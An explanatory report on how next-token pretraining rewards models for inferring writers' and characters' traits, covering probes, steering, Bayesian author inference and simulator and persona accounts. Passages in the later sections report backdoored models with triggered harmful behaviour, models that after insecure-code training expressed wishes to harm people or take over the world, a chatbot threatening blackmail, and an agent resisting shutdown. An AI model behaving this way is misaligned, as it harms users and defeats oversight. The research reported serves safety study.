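# Why pretraining on human-written text yields compact author and character variables in language models

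## Language models, hidden variables and what compact means

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large collection of mostly human-written documents, then train it further to act as an assistant. Readers can often infer things that a document never states, such as whether the writer is honest, how much they know, or whether a character means harm. Statisticians call such a property a latent variable because it shapes the data without appearing in it. Researchers have repeatedly found internal estimates of these properties inside language models, and several of the estimates seem to take up very little of the network's activity. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how, do not yet know why training on human text has this result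 or whether it will continue as models grow.

### From tokens to an assistant

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Predictions are scored by the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token, averaged over the text. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits per token.

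Suppose the text "The soup was cold" is four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/8, 1/64, 1/2 and 1/16. Encoding them takes 3, 6, 1 and 4 bits, so the total is 14 bits and the loss is 3.5 bits per token. If earlier text had made it clear that an angry customer was writing, the model might have given "cold" a probability of 1/4 instead. This good guess about the writer would save 2 bits on "cold" and lower the loss to 3 bits per token.

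An arithmetic coder, a standard compression program, can use a model's probabilities to store a text in roughly the total number of bits calculated for its tokens, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains. Training a language model therefore amounts to training a compressor, the central point of *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). Different models split text into different tokens, so researchers often divide the total by the number of bytes rather than tokens, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) does. The soup sentence has 17 one-byte characters, so its 14 bits come to about 0.82 bits per byte. That is near the real figure for good models. *Know Your Limits* (2025) quotes 0.85 bits per byte for a transformer on Wikipedia text, compared with 2.58 for gzip, an ordinary compression program.

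*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the making of a family of open models. The first stage, pretraining, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens followed, with more mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage on long documents. These stages produced a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to act as an assistant. But the developers deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning in the 100-billion-token stage, so even the base model had already been trained on some assistant-like text.

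Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3's post-training had three steps: imitating example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that meet some test. For the larger model, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

### Directions in the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For each token a transformer holds a long list of numbers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Every layer takes this list as its input and adds its own output back in. At any depth, then, the list is a plain sum:

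residual stream at layer L = token embedding + everything that layers 1 to L have added

The embedding is the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the network. Small models have hundreds of numbers per token, and large ones can have tens of thousands.

The individual numbers in the list have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for a property along a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of all the numbers. They hope that the stream's position along some direction tracks a property such as how hostile the text is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this idea as an approximation that holds in some settings and lists counterexamples in which a concept lies on a curve or spreads over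 several interacting subspaces.

Four tools do most of the work.

A linear probe is a simple classifier. The researcher collects texts with and without a property, records the residual stream on each, and fits one weight to each number in the stream so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the reason for keeping probes linear, which is that a more elaborate classifier may learn to compute a property that the network never uses. Even a linear probe trained to recognise grammatical categories may really be recognising particular words. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) stresses that a high score shows only that the information is available, not how much it shapes the network's activity. A common safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does.

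A researcher can compute a difference-of-means direction without fitting, by averaging the residual stream over texts that show a trait and subtracting its average over texts that do not.

In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of such a direction to the residual stream while the model generates text, then checks whether the output changes. If adding a "hostility" direction makes the text hostile, that is evidence that the direction has some causal influence, which a probe alone cannot provide. But it doesn't explain the behavior. Barez and colleagues warn that adding a direction may disturb several features at once, and that a direction found on one kind of text may fail on another.

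Principal component analysis finds the axis along which a set of points varies most, then the next such axis at right angles to it, and so on. Each axis accounts for a share of the total variance, and if a handful account for most of it, the points lie close to a space with only that many dimensions. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked three chat models to play 275 roles, from *gamer* to *oracle*, and computed the average activity for each role. Some roles yielded both a full and a half-hearted performance, so there were roughly 400 points per model. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, covered 70% of the variance. With 400 unrelated directions, covering the same share would have needed more than 200 components.

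The 70% figure is a share of the differences between the averages for these particular roles, which came from a list that another language model helped write. On ordinary chat answers, the components of the same role space accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activity. The rest presumably has to do with content and syntax.

### Author, character and Assistant

In a forum post the writer and the speaker are usually the same person, but in fiction they are different. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an example written by a base model. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David has secretly been after the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue that story well, a model needs to estimate what David wants and how far he will go to get it. It also needs to estimate what the writer is like, since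 the writer may be scrupulous and may disapprove of David.

An author variable is the model's internal estimate of a trait of whoever is writing the text. A character variable is its estimate of a trait of someone who speaks or acts in the text. When a kind novelist writes a cruel villain, the two variables for kindness have opposite values. Marks and colleagues also compare the network itself to an author, but here "author" means the person who seems to have written the document.

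The Assistant is a character too. When a user types a question into a chat product, the software formats the exchange as a dialogue, and the model writes the turns of a speaker called the Assistant. This works crudely even before post-training. Marks and colleagues cite an early experiment in which researchers prompted a base model with fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, and the model continued in the same manner. Marks and colleagues also distinguish "the Assistant", the character, from "AI assistants", the complete systems that people use. A persona is a set of traits that tend to occur together, and a model can write in its voice.

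Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, note that recent papers use persona, trait, role and character interchangeably, and they decline to settle how the terms should be used. But the distinction affects what an experiment measures. The standard way to find a persona vector (a direction for a trait such as "evil") is to instruct a chat model to behave in an evil way. Base models have not been trained to follow such instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a malicious man called Alex and had the model continue his story. Both directions get the same label, but the first method finds a trait of the Assistant and the second a trait of Alex. Experiments are needed to establish whether these are the same variable inside the network.

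### Four senses of compact

People who call a trait compact may mean any of four things.

1. *Few bits.* A short message is enough to specify the trait, given what the model already contains.
2. *Readable.* The trait's value can be read off along one direction.
3. *A broad lever.* Moving the model's activity along one direction changes many different behaviours.
4. *Few shared dimensions.* A large set of traits, taken together, spans only a small number of dimensions.

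These four senses are easy to confuse because a trait could be compact in all of them, but an invented example shows that a trait can need few bits without being readable. Suppose a model's entire training data consists of letters from one town, where every writer is either honest or a swindler. Honest writers are formal with strangers and casual with friends, and swindlers do the reverse. Suppose also that the network has one direction for formality and another for whether the recipient is a friend. Honesty takes only one bit to specify, but it depends on the combination of these two features, so no linear boundary separates the honest writers' letters from the swindlers', and a linear probe classifies at most three of the four combinations correctly.

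Suppose next that some layer works out the match and adds the answer along a separate direction. A probe can now read honesty perfectly, but changing that direction may not affect much of what the model writes. If later layers use it only to choose between "Yours faithfully" and "Your friend", steering along it will change how letters end without removing any false promises.

Even if the direction is broad and also affects promises, prices and excuses, the network might need many other directions to represent the townspeople. They differ in forty traits, including courage, thrift and piety, and the network might give each trait a separate direction at right angles to the rest. Each trait would be simple on its own, but the set would fill forty dimensions. Alternatively, all forty traits might be mixtures of three underlying numbers, which is what "few shared dimensions" means. Few dimensions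 can still require many bits, since specifying three numbers to one part in a thousand takes about thirty.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that in real models too, the direction that reads a concept best is not the one that steers it best. The result held in all three chat models they tested, each from a different developer. For each concept, they built a continuous range of directions, starting from the plain difference of means. Directions further along the range increasingly discount any axis along which texts of the same class already vary a lot, which makes for a better classifier. They tested each direction both as a probe and as a steering vector, holding constant the disturbance to unrelated text. The best probe for truthfulness shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means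 did. For sentiment the gap was much smaller, and the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means. How well a direction works as a probe is therefore weak evidence of how well it steers, and how weak depends on the concept. The experiment also measured only one behaviour per concept, so it did not test whether a single direction can change many behaviours.

The few-bits sense is the hardest to measure. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) offers one precise measure, defining the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task with access to the model's weights. Nobody can compute that minimum exactly, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper limit. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction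 following, and for some of these a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. With pretraining alone, reaching a model's best performance typically took a program of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude. These tasks are skills, and applying the same measure to honesty would first require an agreed way to score it.

A trait takes few bits to specify when the model has already learned it in pretraining, because the bits only have to select it. For example, if one writer in a thousand is a swindler and the model has already learned well how swindlers write, specifying that a particular writer is a swindler takes about ten bits. Describing swindling to a model whose training data contained no examples of it would take far more.

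### Inspection and accident

The traits that matter most for safety are value dispositions, which are broad tendencies in what a model aims at or refuses, such as honesty or willingness to do harm. If these dispositions are compact, that could both help and hurt developers, but the benefit and the harm depend on different senses of "compact".

To inspect a model, auditors need to be able to read its internal representations. Marks and colleagues expect the network to represent deception by the Assistant much as it represents deception by people in the training text, which would give auditors plenty of examples from which to build a probe. Simple probes have worked in at least one experiment, by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), which Barez and colleagues describe. It studied models with a hidden harmful behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues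 built a difference-of-means direction from short exchanges in which the Assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. None of these exchanges contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but the direction still separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. They suspected that the two kinds of prompt lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so the result is encouraging for detection but less informative about how the model represents danger.

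An accidental change of character requires a direction that governs many behaviours, so that training meant to change one of them changes the others too. It is more likely when selecting a different character takes little information, because a modest set of examples may then supply it. Something like this happened in experiments that Marks and colleagues describe. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models went on to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, although the programming examples mentioned neither.

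## Why predicting the next word rewards inferring the writer's traits

Nobody labels pretraining documents by how honest or malicious their writers were, and the loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to tokens. So if training produces an internal estimate of the writer's honesty, it must be because the estimate improves those probabilities. By elementary probability, a perfect predictor would have to behave as if it were estimating such traits, but a real network, with limited capacity and imperfect training, may not do so.

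### A corpus as a mixture of authors

Suppose that authors come in several types, that one author writes each document, and that the types differ in what they tend to write. Someone who has read only the opening of a document does not know the author's type, so the best available prediction averages over the types:

P(next token | text so far) = sum over types of P(type | text so far) × P(next token | type, text so far)

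P(type | text so far) is the posterior probability of a type, meaning its probability given the text so far. The formula holds for any way of sorting authors, even a useless one such as by birthday. Sorting by a trait helps prediction only if the trait affects what authors write next and the text so far contains evidence about it.

One can measure the help in bits. Suppose an informant told the model the value of a trait T partway through a document. Averaged over documents, an ideal predictor would then save this many bits on the next token:

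I(T; next token | text so far)

This quantity is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much knowing T reduces uncertainty about the next token, beyond what the text so far has already done. Replacing "next token" with "coming text" gives the reduction in uncertainty about everything that follows. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) proved that the link between this loss and mutual information follows from the requirement that discarding irrelevant detail from what is being predicted should never make a hint more valuable. When there are at least three possible outcomes, any measure of a hint's value that meets this requirement must be mutual information, up to a scale factor.

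But a language model has no informant. It has to work out T from the text, so what it gains is an advantage over a model that reads the same text and ignores the evidence about the writer. In the simplest case, where an author's statements are independent of one another once T is known, the gain is:

saving from inferring T = I(T; next statement) − I(T; next statement | text so far)

The benefit of inferring the writer's traits is how much a hint about them would have helped prediction at the start of the document, minus how much it would still help now. These amounts are equal on the first line, so inference provides no benefit there. Far into a long document, a hint would barely help because the model could already have inferred the traits from the text.

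### Careless authors, worked through

Suppose that 10% of the authors in a corpus are careless with the truth, and half of their claims are false. Of the other authors' claims, 5% are false. To keep the arithmetic simple, we consider only whether each claim is true.

A claim is false with probability 0.5 if the author is careless and 0.05 if the author is careful, so each false claim multiplies the odds of a careless author by ten. The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 10 to 9, 100 to 9 and 1,000 to 9 after one, two and three false claims. Each false claim adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the log odds.

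| False claims so far | Log-odds of a careless author | Probability of a careless author | Cost of another false claim if the model tracks the author | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.2 | 0.10 | 3.4 bits | 3.4 bits |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.8 bits | 3.4 bits |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 1.1 bits | 3.4 bits |
| 3 | 4.7 | 0.99 | 1.0 bit | 3.4 bits |

A model that tracks the author gives a fourth false claim a probability of almost one half, while a model that does not track the author gives every false claim 9.5%, the rate across the whole corpus.

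If the fourth claim turns out to be true, the tracking model's loss on it is about 1.0 bit, while the other model's is only 0.14. But tracking still lowers the expected loss on that claim by about 0.76 bits. A hint at this point would save only another 0.006 bits. After the first false claim, when the text did not yet show which type of author was writing, a hint would have saved about 0.20 bits.

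A true claim is 1.9 times as likely from a careful author, so each one subtracts 0.64 from the log-odds. After three false claims in a row, it would take eight true ones to make a careful author more likely again.

The topics of the earlier claims don't matter here. A false claim about vitamins and a false claim about the Battle of Hastings each add ln 10 to the running total, and that one number is all the model needs to predict whether the next claim is false.

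That conclusion depends on the setup. If some authors were careless only about medicine, the model would need separate totals for different topics. If carelessness came in many degrees instead of two, the model would need to count true and false claims separately, because 3 false claims out of 4 and 30 out of 40 give the same estimated rate, but the second estimate is more certain. Even when the ideal calculation uses a single number, a network could store that information in a more scattered form than a single direction.

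### Malice and deference

Evidence of malice adds up in the same way if malicious writers and characters differ from others in many of the things they say and do. A character who lies to a friend is more likely than most to read her letters, and one who has done both is more likely to rob her. Each act adds to the log-odds of malice, and the total changes predictions of acts that look quite different. But the evidence may arrive unevenly. A swindler's letter can read like anyone else's for a page, until a request for a bank password multiplies the odds of malice by several hundred.

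In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured how evidence about character adds up in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. They gave it up to 128 examples in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a psychopathic, narcissistic or Machiavellian person would, or as someone with one of two nihilistic outlooks. Then they measured the probability that its next answer would fit the same persona. The probability followed an S-shaped curve, as it should if the log-odds climb from a low starting point. With N examples, the log-odds rose in proportion to N raised to a power below one, rather than by a constant step per example, so the fiftieth example added less than the fifth.

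Bigelow and colleagues' formula treats steering as a change of prior and has four fitted constants. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. Other smooth S-shaped formulas might do about as well, so the result is consistent with the network computing a running total but doesn't prove that it does.

The argument applies less well to deference. Suppose that when someone proposes a doubtful plan, deferential characters agree 80% of the time and others 40%. Each agreement only doubles the odds that a character is deferential, so three agreements are weaker evidence than one false claim was in the earlier example. Deference also depends on who the character is talking to. A clerk who flatters his manager may bully the cleaner, and a single deference score for the clerk would predict one of those conversations badly.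 A good predictor would need a separate estimate for each relationship, or to combine the clerk's general deference with the other person's rank.

### When a trait is worth tracking

Inferring a writer's trait helps a model predict later text only if the trait persists. If writers switched at random between honesty and carelessness from one sentence to the next, seeing three false claims would not help the model predict whether the fourth was false. Traits can also change when the author does, as in a comment thread, where a model must start a new estimate with each new name.

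Text from several pages back can still help predict what comes next. In the mid-twentieth century Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess missing text and concluded that context beyond about 100 characters added little. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the measurement with language models instead of people, and in many cases predictions kept improving up to at least 10,000 characters. The improvement could come from the topic, the plot or the characters' names as easily as from the author's temperament. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) models the slow improvement as a reader's shrinking uncertainty about a hidden grammar behind the text, an idea similar to a hidden author. But the theory assumes this explanation, and the measurements don't favor it over others.

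The trait must also affect many later tokens. Whether a novelist is left-handed lasts a lifetime and hardly changes a page.

Finally, inferring a writer's traits improves prediction only when nearby words don't already provide the same information. If a careless author introduced every false claim with "what doctors won't tell you", a model could predict the falsehood from those five words, and using the previous page would not help. Deferential writing often contains similar markers, such as "sir" or "if I may".

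In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sentences generated from 32 artificial grammars. Some models saw only the sentences. For others, half of the training sentences began with labels that fully or partly identified the grammar. The loss was much lower when labels were present at test time, so knowing the grammar helped prediction considerably. Without labels at test time, all the models had about the same average loss.

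Although the averages were equal, the models differed greatly early in a sentence. After five tokens, linear probes could identify the grammar from the activity of the models trained without labels, but did no better than chance on those trained with three or five labels. Asked to complete a sentence from its first five tokens, the model trained without labels produced a grammatical result 81% of the time, compared with 7% for the one trained with three labels and 0% for the one trained with five. By 25 tokens, the models performed about equally well. The models that had often been given the answer were worse at inferring it from little evidence, as one would expect if models learn to infer because they are rewarded for better predictions. Real documents also have labels, such as bylines and web addresses, which may weaken the incentive to infer the same facts from prose.

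### Beliefs, desires and intentions

"Careless" and "malicious" describe how a writer tends to behave, and different states of mind can produce the same behaviour. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes in more detail what can be inferred about a writer. It uses the belief-desire-intention model from the philosophy of action to describe, in three steps, how a corpus is produced.

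1. A population supplies an agent with beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be.
2. Given B and D, the agent forms an intention I to communicate something.
3. The agent writes an utterance U to carry out I.

The training data contains only text. Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". A model can predict these words using grammar and some general knowledge. But if the next word is "sentient", a plausible continuation depends on what else a person with that odd belief would think, even though the belief is false and rare in the training text.

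The three steps matter for value dispositions because they separate different causes of the same false claim. Someone who writes that a bracelet cures arthritis may believe it, or may want to sell bracelets. The seller is more likely to mention a price, and the believer is more likely to describe wearing one. A model that inferred only "makes false claims" would predict these details less well, so training on next-word prediction rewards estimating belief and desire separately wherever the later text distinguishes them.

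Andreas claims that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer partial and approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of other agents mentioned in it. This report calls the former author variables and the latter character variables. Andreas also argues that these representations then drive the output, much as a person's state of mind drives what they write, and illustrates both claims with a toy encyclopedia written by artificial authors with conflicting beliefs.

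For desires, Andreas's evidence from real models is an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%, though neither prompt contained any information about the questions. This fits the claim that models adjust to a writer's apparent aims. But the experimenters varied only the prompt and did not look inside the network, so the result is weaker evidence for an internal variable. Andreas also points out that 42% of the answers were wrong even with the professor prompt.

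Andreas stresses that a language model generating text from scratch, unlike a human author, is not committed to any beliefs when it starts. Each word it samples narrows the range of people who could have written the text, and later words have to fit someone in that range.

### In-context learning as inference

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", though it was never explicitly trained to learn from lists of examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) derives this ability from the mixture formula. In this theory, every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual format of a short biography, which determines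 which words tend to follow which. A model must infer the concept from the opening to predict such documents well, and it can then do the same with a prompt.

Prompts are difficult because they look unlike training documents. A biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between examples is misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues divide the prompt's probability under each wrong concept by its probability under the right one. If the logarithm of this ratio averages r per example, then after n examples the wrong concept's weight relative to the right one is proportional to exp(n × r), which shrinks exponentially when r is negative. This is the careless-author calculation again, with examples in place of claims. Their main theorem is that if the evidence inside each example outweighs the confusion at the joins, the model's predictions become as good as possible with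 unlimited examples. When two concepts are too similar to meet this condition, the extra error still shrinks as the examples get longer, roughly in inverse proportion to their length.

An experiment tested the theory on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Transformers trained on this mixture learned from examples in a prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. Transformers trained on a single concept did not learn this way, and neither did those trained on random sequences that contained every possible transition between tokens. Variety in the training data was therefore not enough without the mixture of concepts. Learning also failed when the prompt used a concept absent from training. If author traits work similarly, a prompt can select only a kind of writer that the training data contained.

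A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), describes a later result that bounds the prediction error from having to infer which source a text came from. For data from a mixture of N sources, this error is at most on the order of log(N) divided by the length of the context. Picking out one type of author in a thousand takes about ten bits, which is only 0.01 bits per token over a thousand tokens.

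Xie and colleagues assume in their proof that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly, and a biography format is very different from a character trait. The theorem describes what an ideal predictor does with a prompt, but not whether the network has a separate variable for the concept or where that variable would be.

### Could style cues do the work?

A model might predict a writer's text well without any author variable, by learning enough direct associations within the text. For example, careless writers use more exclamation marks, so the model could learn that one exclamation mark makes others more likely. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) presents direct associations and a hidden variable as alternative ways to model the same text. Either a distant word directly affects the next one, or each document has a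 hidden context that affects all its words. The paper adopts the hidden context, but as a modelling choice.

Older evidence gives some reason to doubt that predicting the next word rewards inferring the writer's traits. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) tested transformers trained on Wikipedia by degrading the more distant context. Shuffling the words within each sentence, or deleting everything except the nouns, removed less than 15% of the usable information. Nouns alone carry little information about a writer's character, so these models were probably tracking the topic. But Wikipedia is a poor test of whether models infer authors' traits, since many people edit each article and the house style suppresses individual voices.

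Authors differ in both what they write about and how they write. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model on the books of each of eight novelists, from Jane Austen to H. G. Wells, and tested it on books it had not seen. Every model predicted its own author best. When the researchers hid function words, such as "the" and "of", the models still reliably identified six of the eight authors. With only the function words left, they identified five. Knowing the author therefore improves next-word prediction, although each of these models had learned one author during training and did not have to infer the author from the text.

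Current models can identify authors when asked to. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, whose authorship had never been public. Without a list of candidates, it named the right reviewer for 55% of them. Topic alone doesn't explain such results. In a test on 34 recent research papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named an author of 76% from the full text. When it was given five topic keywords instead and asked to name two researchers who work on the problem, it named an author of only 12%.

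But recognising a particular person differs from estimating a trait that many people share. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and of none of the reviews by people it rated as unknown. Desai and colleagues also asked the models directly for a name, so their results don't show whether the models estimate shared traits during ordinary next-word prediction.

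The sceptic's direct associations and the author variable both start from cues in the text. They differ in whether those cues feed a shared estimate of a trait that then affects unrelated predictions. A shared estimate would need fewer links. If fifty kinds of evidence bear on carelessness and carelessness affects two hundred kinds of later statement, direct associations would need 10,000 links, while a shared estimate would need 50 links in and 200 out. A network short of capacity should benefit from using fewer links. But if both produce the same predictions, they have the same loss, so the loss alone does not favour either.

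False claims cluster in news text, so a model can learn that one false claim makes another more likely. An experiment can test whether the model is responding to the falsehood or to the writing style by changing the facts and holding the style fixed. If a false claim about medicine, written in neutral prose, makes the model expect a false claim about history, then stylistic cues such as exclamation marks cannot be the reason.

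### Traits worth a fraction of a bit

The other serious objection is that the reward may be too small. The saving of 2.4 bits on a fourth false claim is rare, because most authors never make four false claims in a row. In the worked example, even knowing every author's type from the start would save an average of only 0.095 bits per claim. If a claim takes twenty tokens, that is less than 0.005 bits per token, or about 0.14% of a loss of 3.5 bits per token.

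Measurements on real users suggest that knowing everything personal about a writer improves prediction by more than this, but not hugely more. *Examination and Extension of Strategies for Improving Personalized Language Modeling via Interpolation* (Shao, Mantravadi and colleagues, 2020) combined a general model of Reddit text, weak by current standards, with a small model of each user's own posts. This improved perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits, by 5.2% for the average user, or roughly 0.08 bits per prediction. The improvement reflects favourite topics, slang and names as well as character, so a trait such as honesty presumably accounts for a small part of it.

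Small improvements in prediction can add up. In the example, not knowing the author's type at the start adds at most 0.47 bits, on average, to a tracking model's total loss, while the benefit of tracking grows with every claim. Over a document of 100 claims, the model's total loss is about 9 bits lower than it would be without tracking. The improvements are also concentrated on particular tokens, where training pushes on the weights much more strongly than the average suggests.

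Average loss is a poor guide to whether a model has learned a hidden variable. Higuchi and colleagues' models had equal losses but differed greatly in how well they could infer the grammar from a short opening. In one of Xie and colleagues' comparisons, a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, had nearly the same loss on new text (1.33 and 1.35), but the transformer learned from examples with 81% accuracy and the LSTM with 96%. A model can therefore learn the variable, or fail to learn it, without much visible effect on its loss.

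Andreas gives further reasons to expect failures. Researchers tried for decades to make programs discover grammar from unlabelled sentences, but training often settled on the wrong hidden structure, even when the programs had stronger built-in constraints than a neural network. A few dozen labelled examples helped dramatically. Pretraining provides few explicit labels for beliefs and desires, although a novelist who calls a character a liar supplies one.

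The incentive to infer a trait should therefore be strong when the trait is common, conspicuous and relevant to much of the text that follows, such as hostility in an argument. It should be weak for concealed malice, because a competent swindler writes like an honest person for most of a letter. The model then has little evidence of the malice, and knowing about it would help predict few tokens.

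## Simulator, role-play and persona accounts of language models

Training on next-word prediction rewards a model for estimating a writer's traits, but this leaves open what kind of thing the trained model is. Four related accounts compare it to a simulator, an improvising actor, a predictor of the world behind a text, and an author who has settled on one main character. All four distinguish the network from the characters in its output. They differ in the extent of their claims about the network's internal variables, and none of them alone explains why a character's traits would be represented compactly.

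### The rule and the characters

In September 2022, a researcher who writes as janus published *Simulators*, an online essay about the GPT models. Writers on AI safety had usually sorted AI systems into agents (which pursue goals), oracles (which answer questions truthfully) and tools (which do one job). janus argued that a model trained to predict text is none of these. It can write as someone with a goal, but the next prompt may call for someone with the opposite goal. It can also answer questions correctly, but if the text so far suggests a misinformed speaker, the loss rewards predicting the wrong answer.

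janus's alternative is an analogy with physics. The laws of physics govern a student taking an exam, but nobody concludes from a wrong answer that the laws of physics have not mastered the course. Another student, governed by the same laws, may get it right. janus therefore distinguishes the simulator, which is the rule the network has learned for continuing text, from the simulacra, which are the characters and other things that appear when the rule runs. To run it, a program repeatedly picks a token at random according to the network's probabilities and adds it to the text.

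On this view, goals and beliefs belong to the characters the model simulates. According to janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis", a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any level of skill up to the model's own limit. A kind character in the output is therefore no evidence that the network itself is kind or has any attitude at all.

janus also rejected the idea that the network is an agent whose single goal is to predict text well. Such an agent might write repetitive text to make its later predictions easier, or resist being shut down. But during pretraining the model only assigns probabilities to text that already exists. It never generates text and deals with the results, so training has no occasion to reward it for choosing words by their effect on later predictions.

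### An improviser with no fixed part

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply words such as "believes" and "deceives" to the role a chatbot plays, so that they can use these words without crediting the network with a human mind. A chat product puts a short hidden description of the character before the conversation. The conversation fills in the rest, and a user can lead the model into playing a very different character. After Microsoft built a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in 2023, the chatbot threatened blackmail and professed love in conversations with users. Shanahan and colleagues point out that rejected lovers and rogue AIs are both familiar figures in the training text.

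Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied one scripted character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits every earlier answer. The earlier text is the same both times, so the network cannot have settled on one object while processing it. Shanahan and colleagues say the objects still consistent with the answers are in "superposition", and they think of a chatbot's character in the same way, as a probability distribution over possible characters.

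If that is right, an internal variable for honesty would resemble a running estimate of the log-odds that the author is careless more than a fixed trait assigned to a character. But Shanahan and colleagues expressly take no position on whether the network represents characters internally. Their vocabulary describes behaviour, and it would apply equally well to a network with no identifiable trait variables.

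### Inferring the world behind the text

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares pretraining to learning to predict what a set of cameras will show. For a language model, the "camera" is the process that turns events in the world into web pages and then into training text. A good predictor would use what the camera has shown to estimate the hidden state of the world, then use that estimate to predict what the camera is likely to show next. A prompt is one more observation, and it can change estimates of earlier events. For example, a prompt containing a report that someone found buried treasure in Toronto would suggest that the treasure was probably already there the day before.

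Hubinger and colleagues think it implausible that larger models, at least, simulate only one person at a time, such as the author. What people write depends on where they are, whom they are answering and what has just happened. The researchers expect a model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant events more roughly, because extra detail improves prediction less and less.

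Unlike the role-play account, this one describes the model's internal variables, which are hidden states corresponding to aspects of the world. But Hubinger and colleagues offer it as a way of thinking about models, and they list alternatives, including that a model is a loose collection of rules of thumb. The account also makes the total state larger, because the author's honesty would be one of very many hidden variables.

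Their account also explains why a prompt cannot directly set a trait such as honesty. A user can only supply text that honest authors tend to produce. Opening a letter with "I am an honest man" may backfire if swindlers write that sentence more often than honest people do. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a more dangerous version of this problem, in which a model predicts the output of another AI system, possibly a malign one, without its users realising.

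### Selecting the Assistant

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues applies these ideas to finished assistants. On this account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished assistant behaves. The theory predicts that training on a response to a given prompt makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

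In its strictest form, this is the same calculation as inferring a type of author, with training examples as the evidence:

P(persona | examples) ∝ P(persona) × product over examples of P(response | prompt, persona)

Suppose a base model gives odds of 1 to 4 that the Assistant is rude rather than courteous, and a courteous Assistant is twice as likely as a rude one to produce each training response. Ten such responses multiply the odds of courtesy by 1,024, so the odds of a rude Assistant fall to 1 to 4,096.

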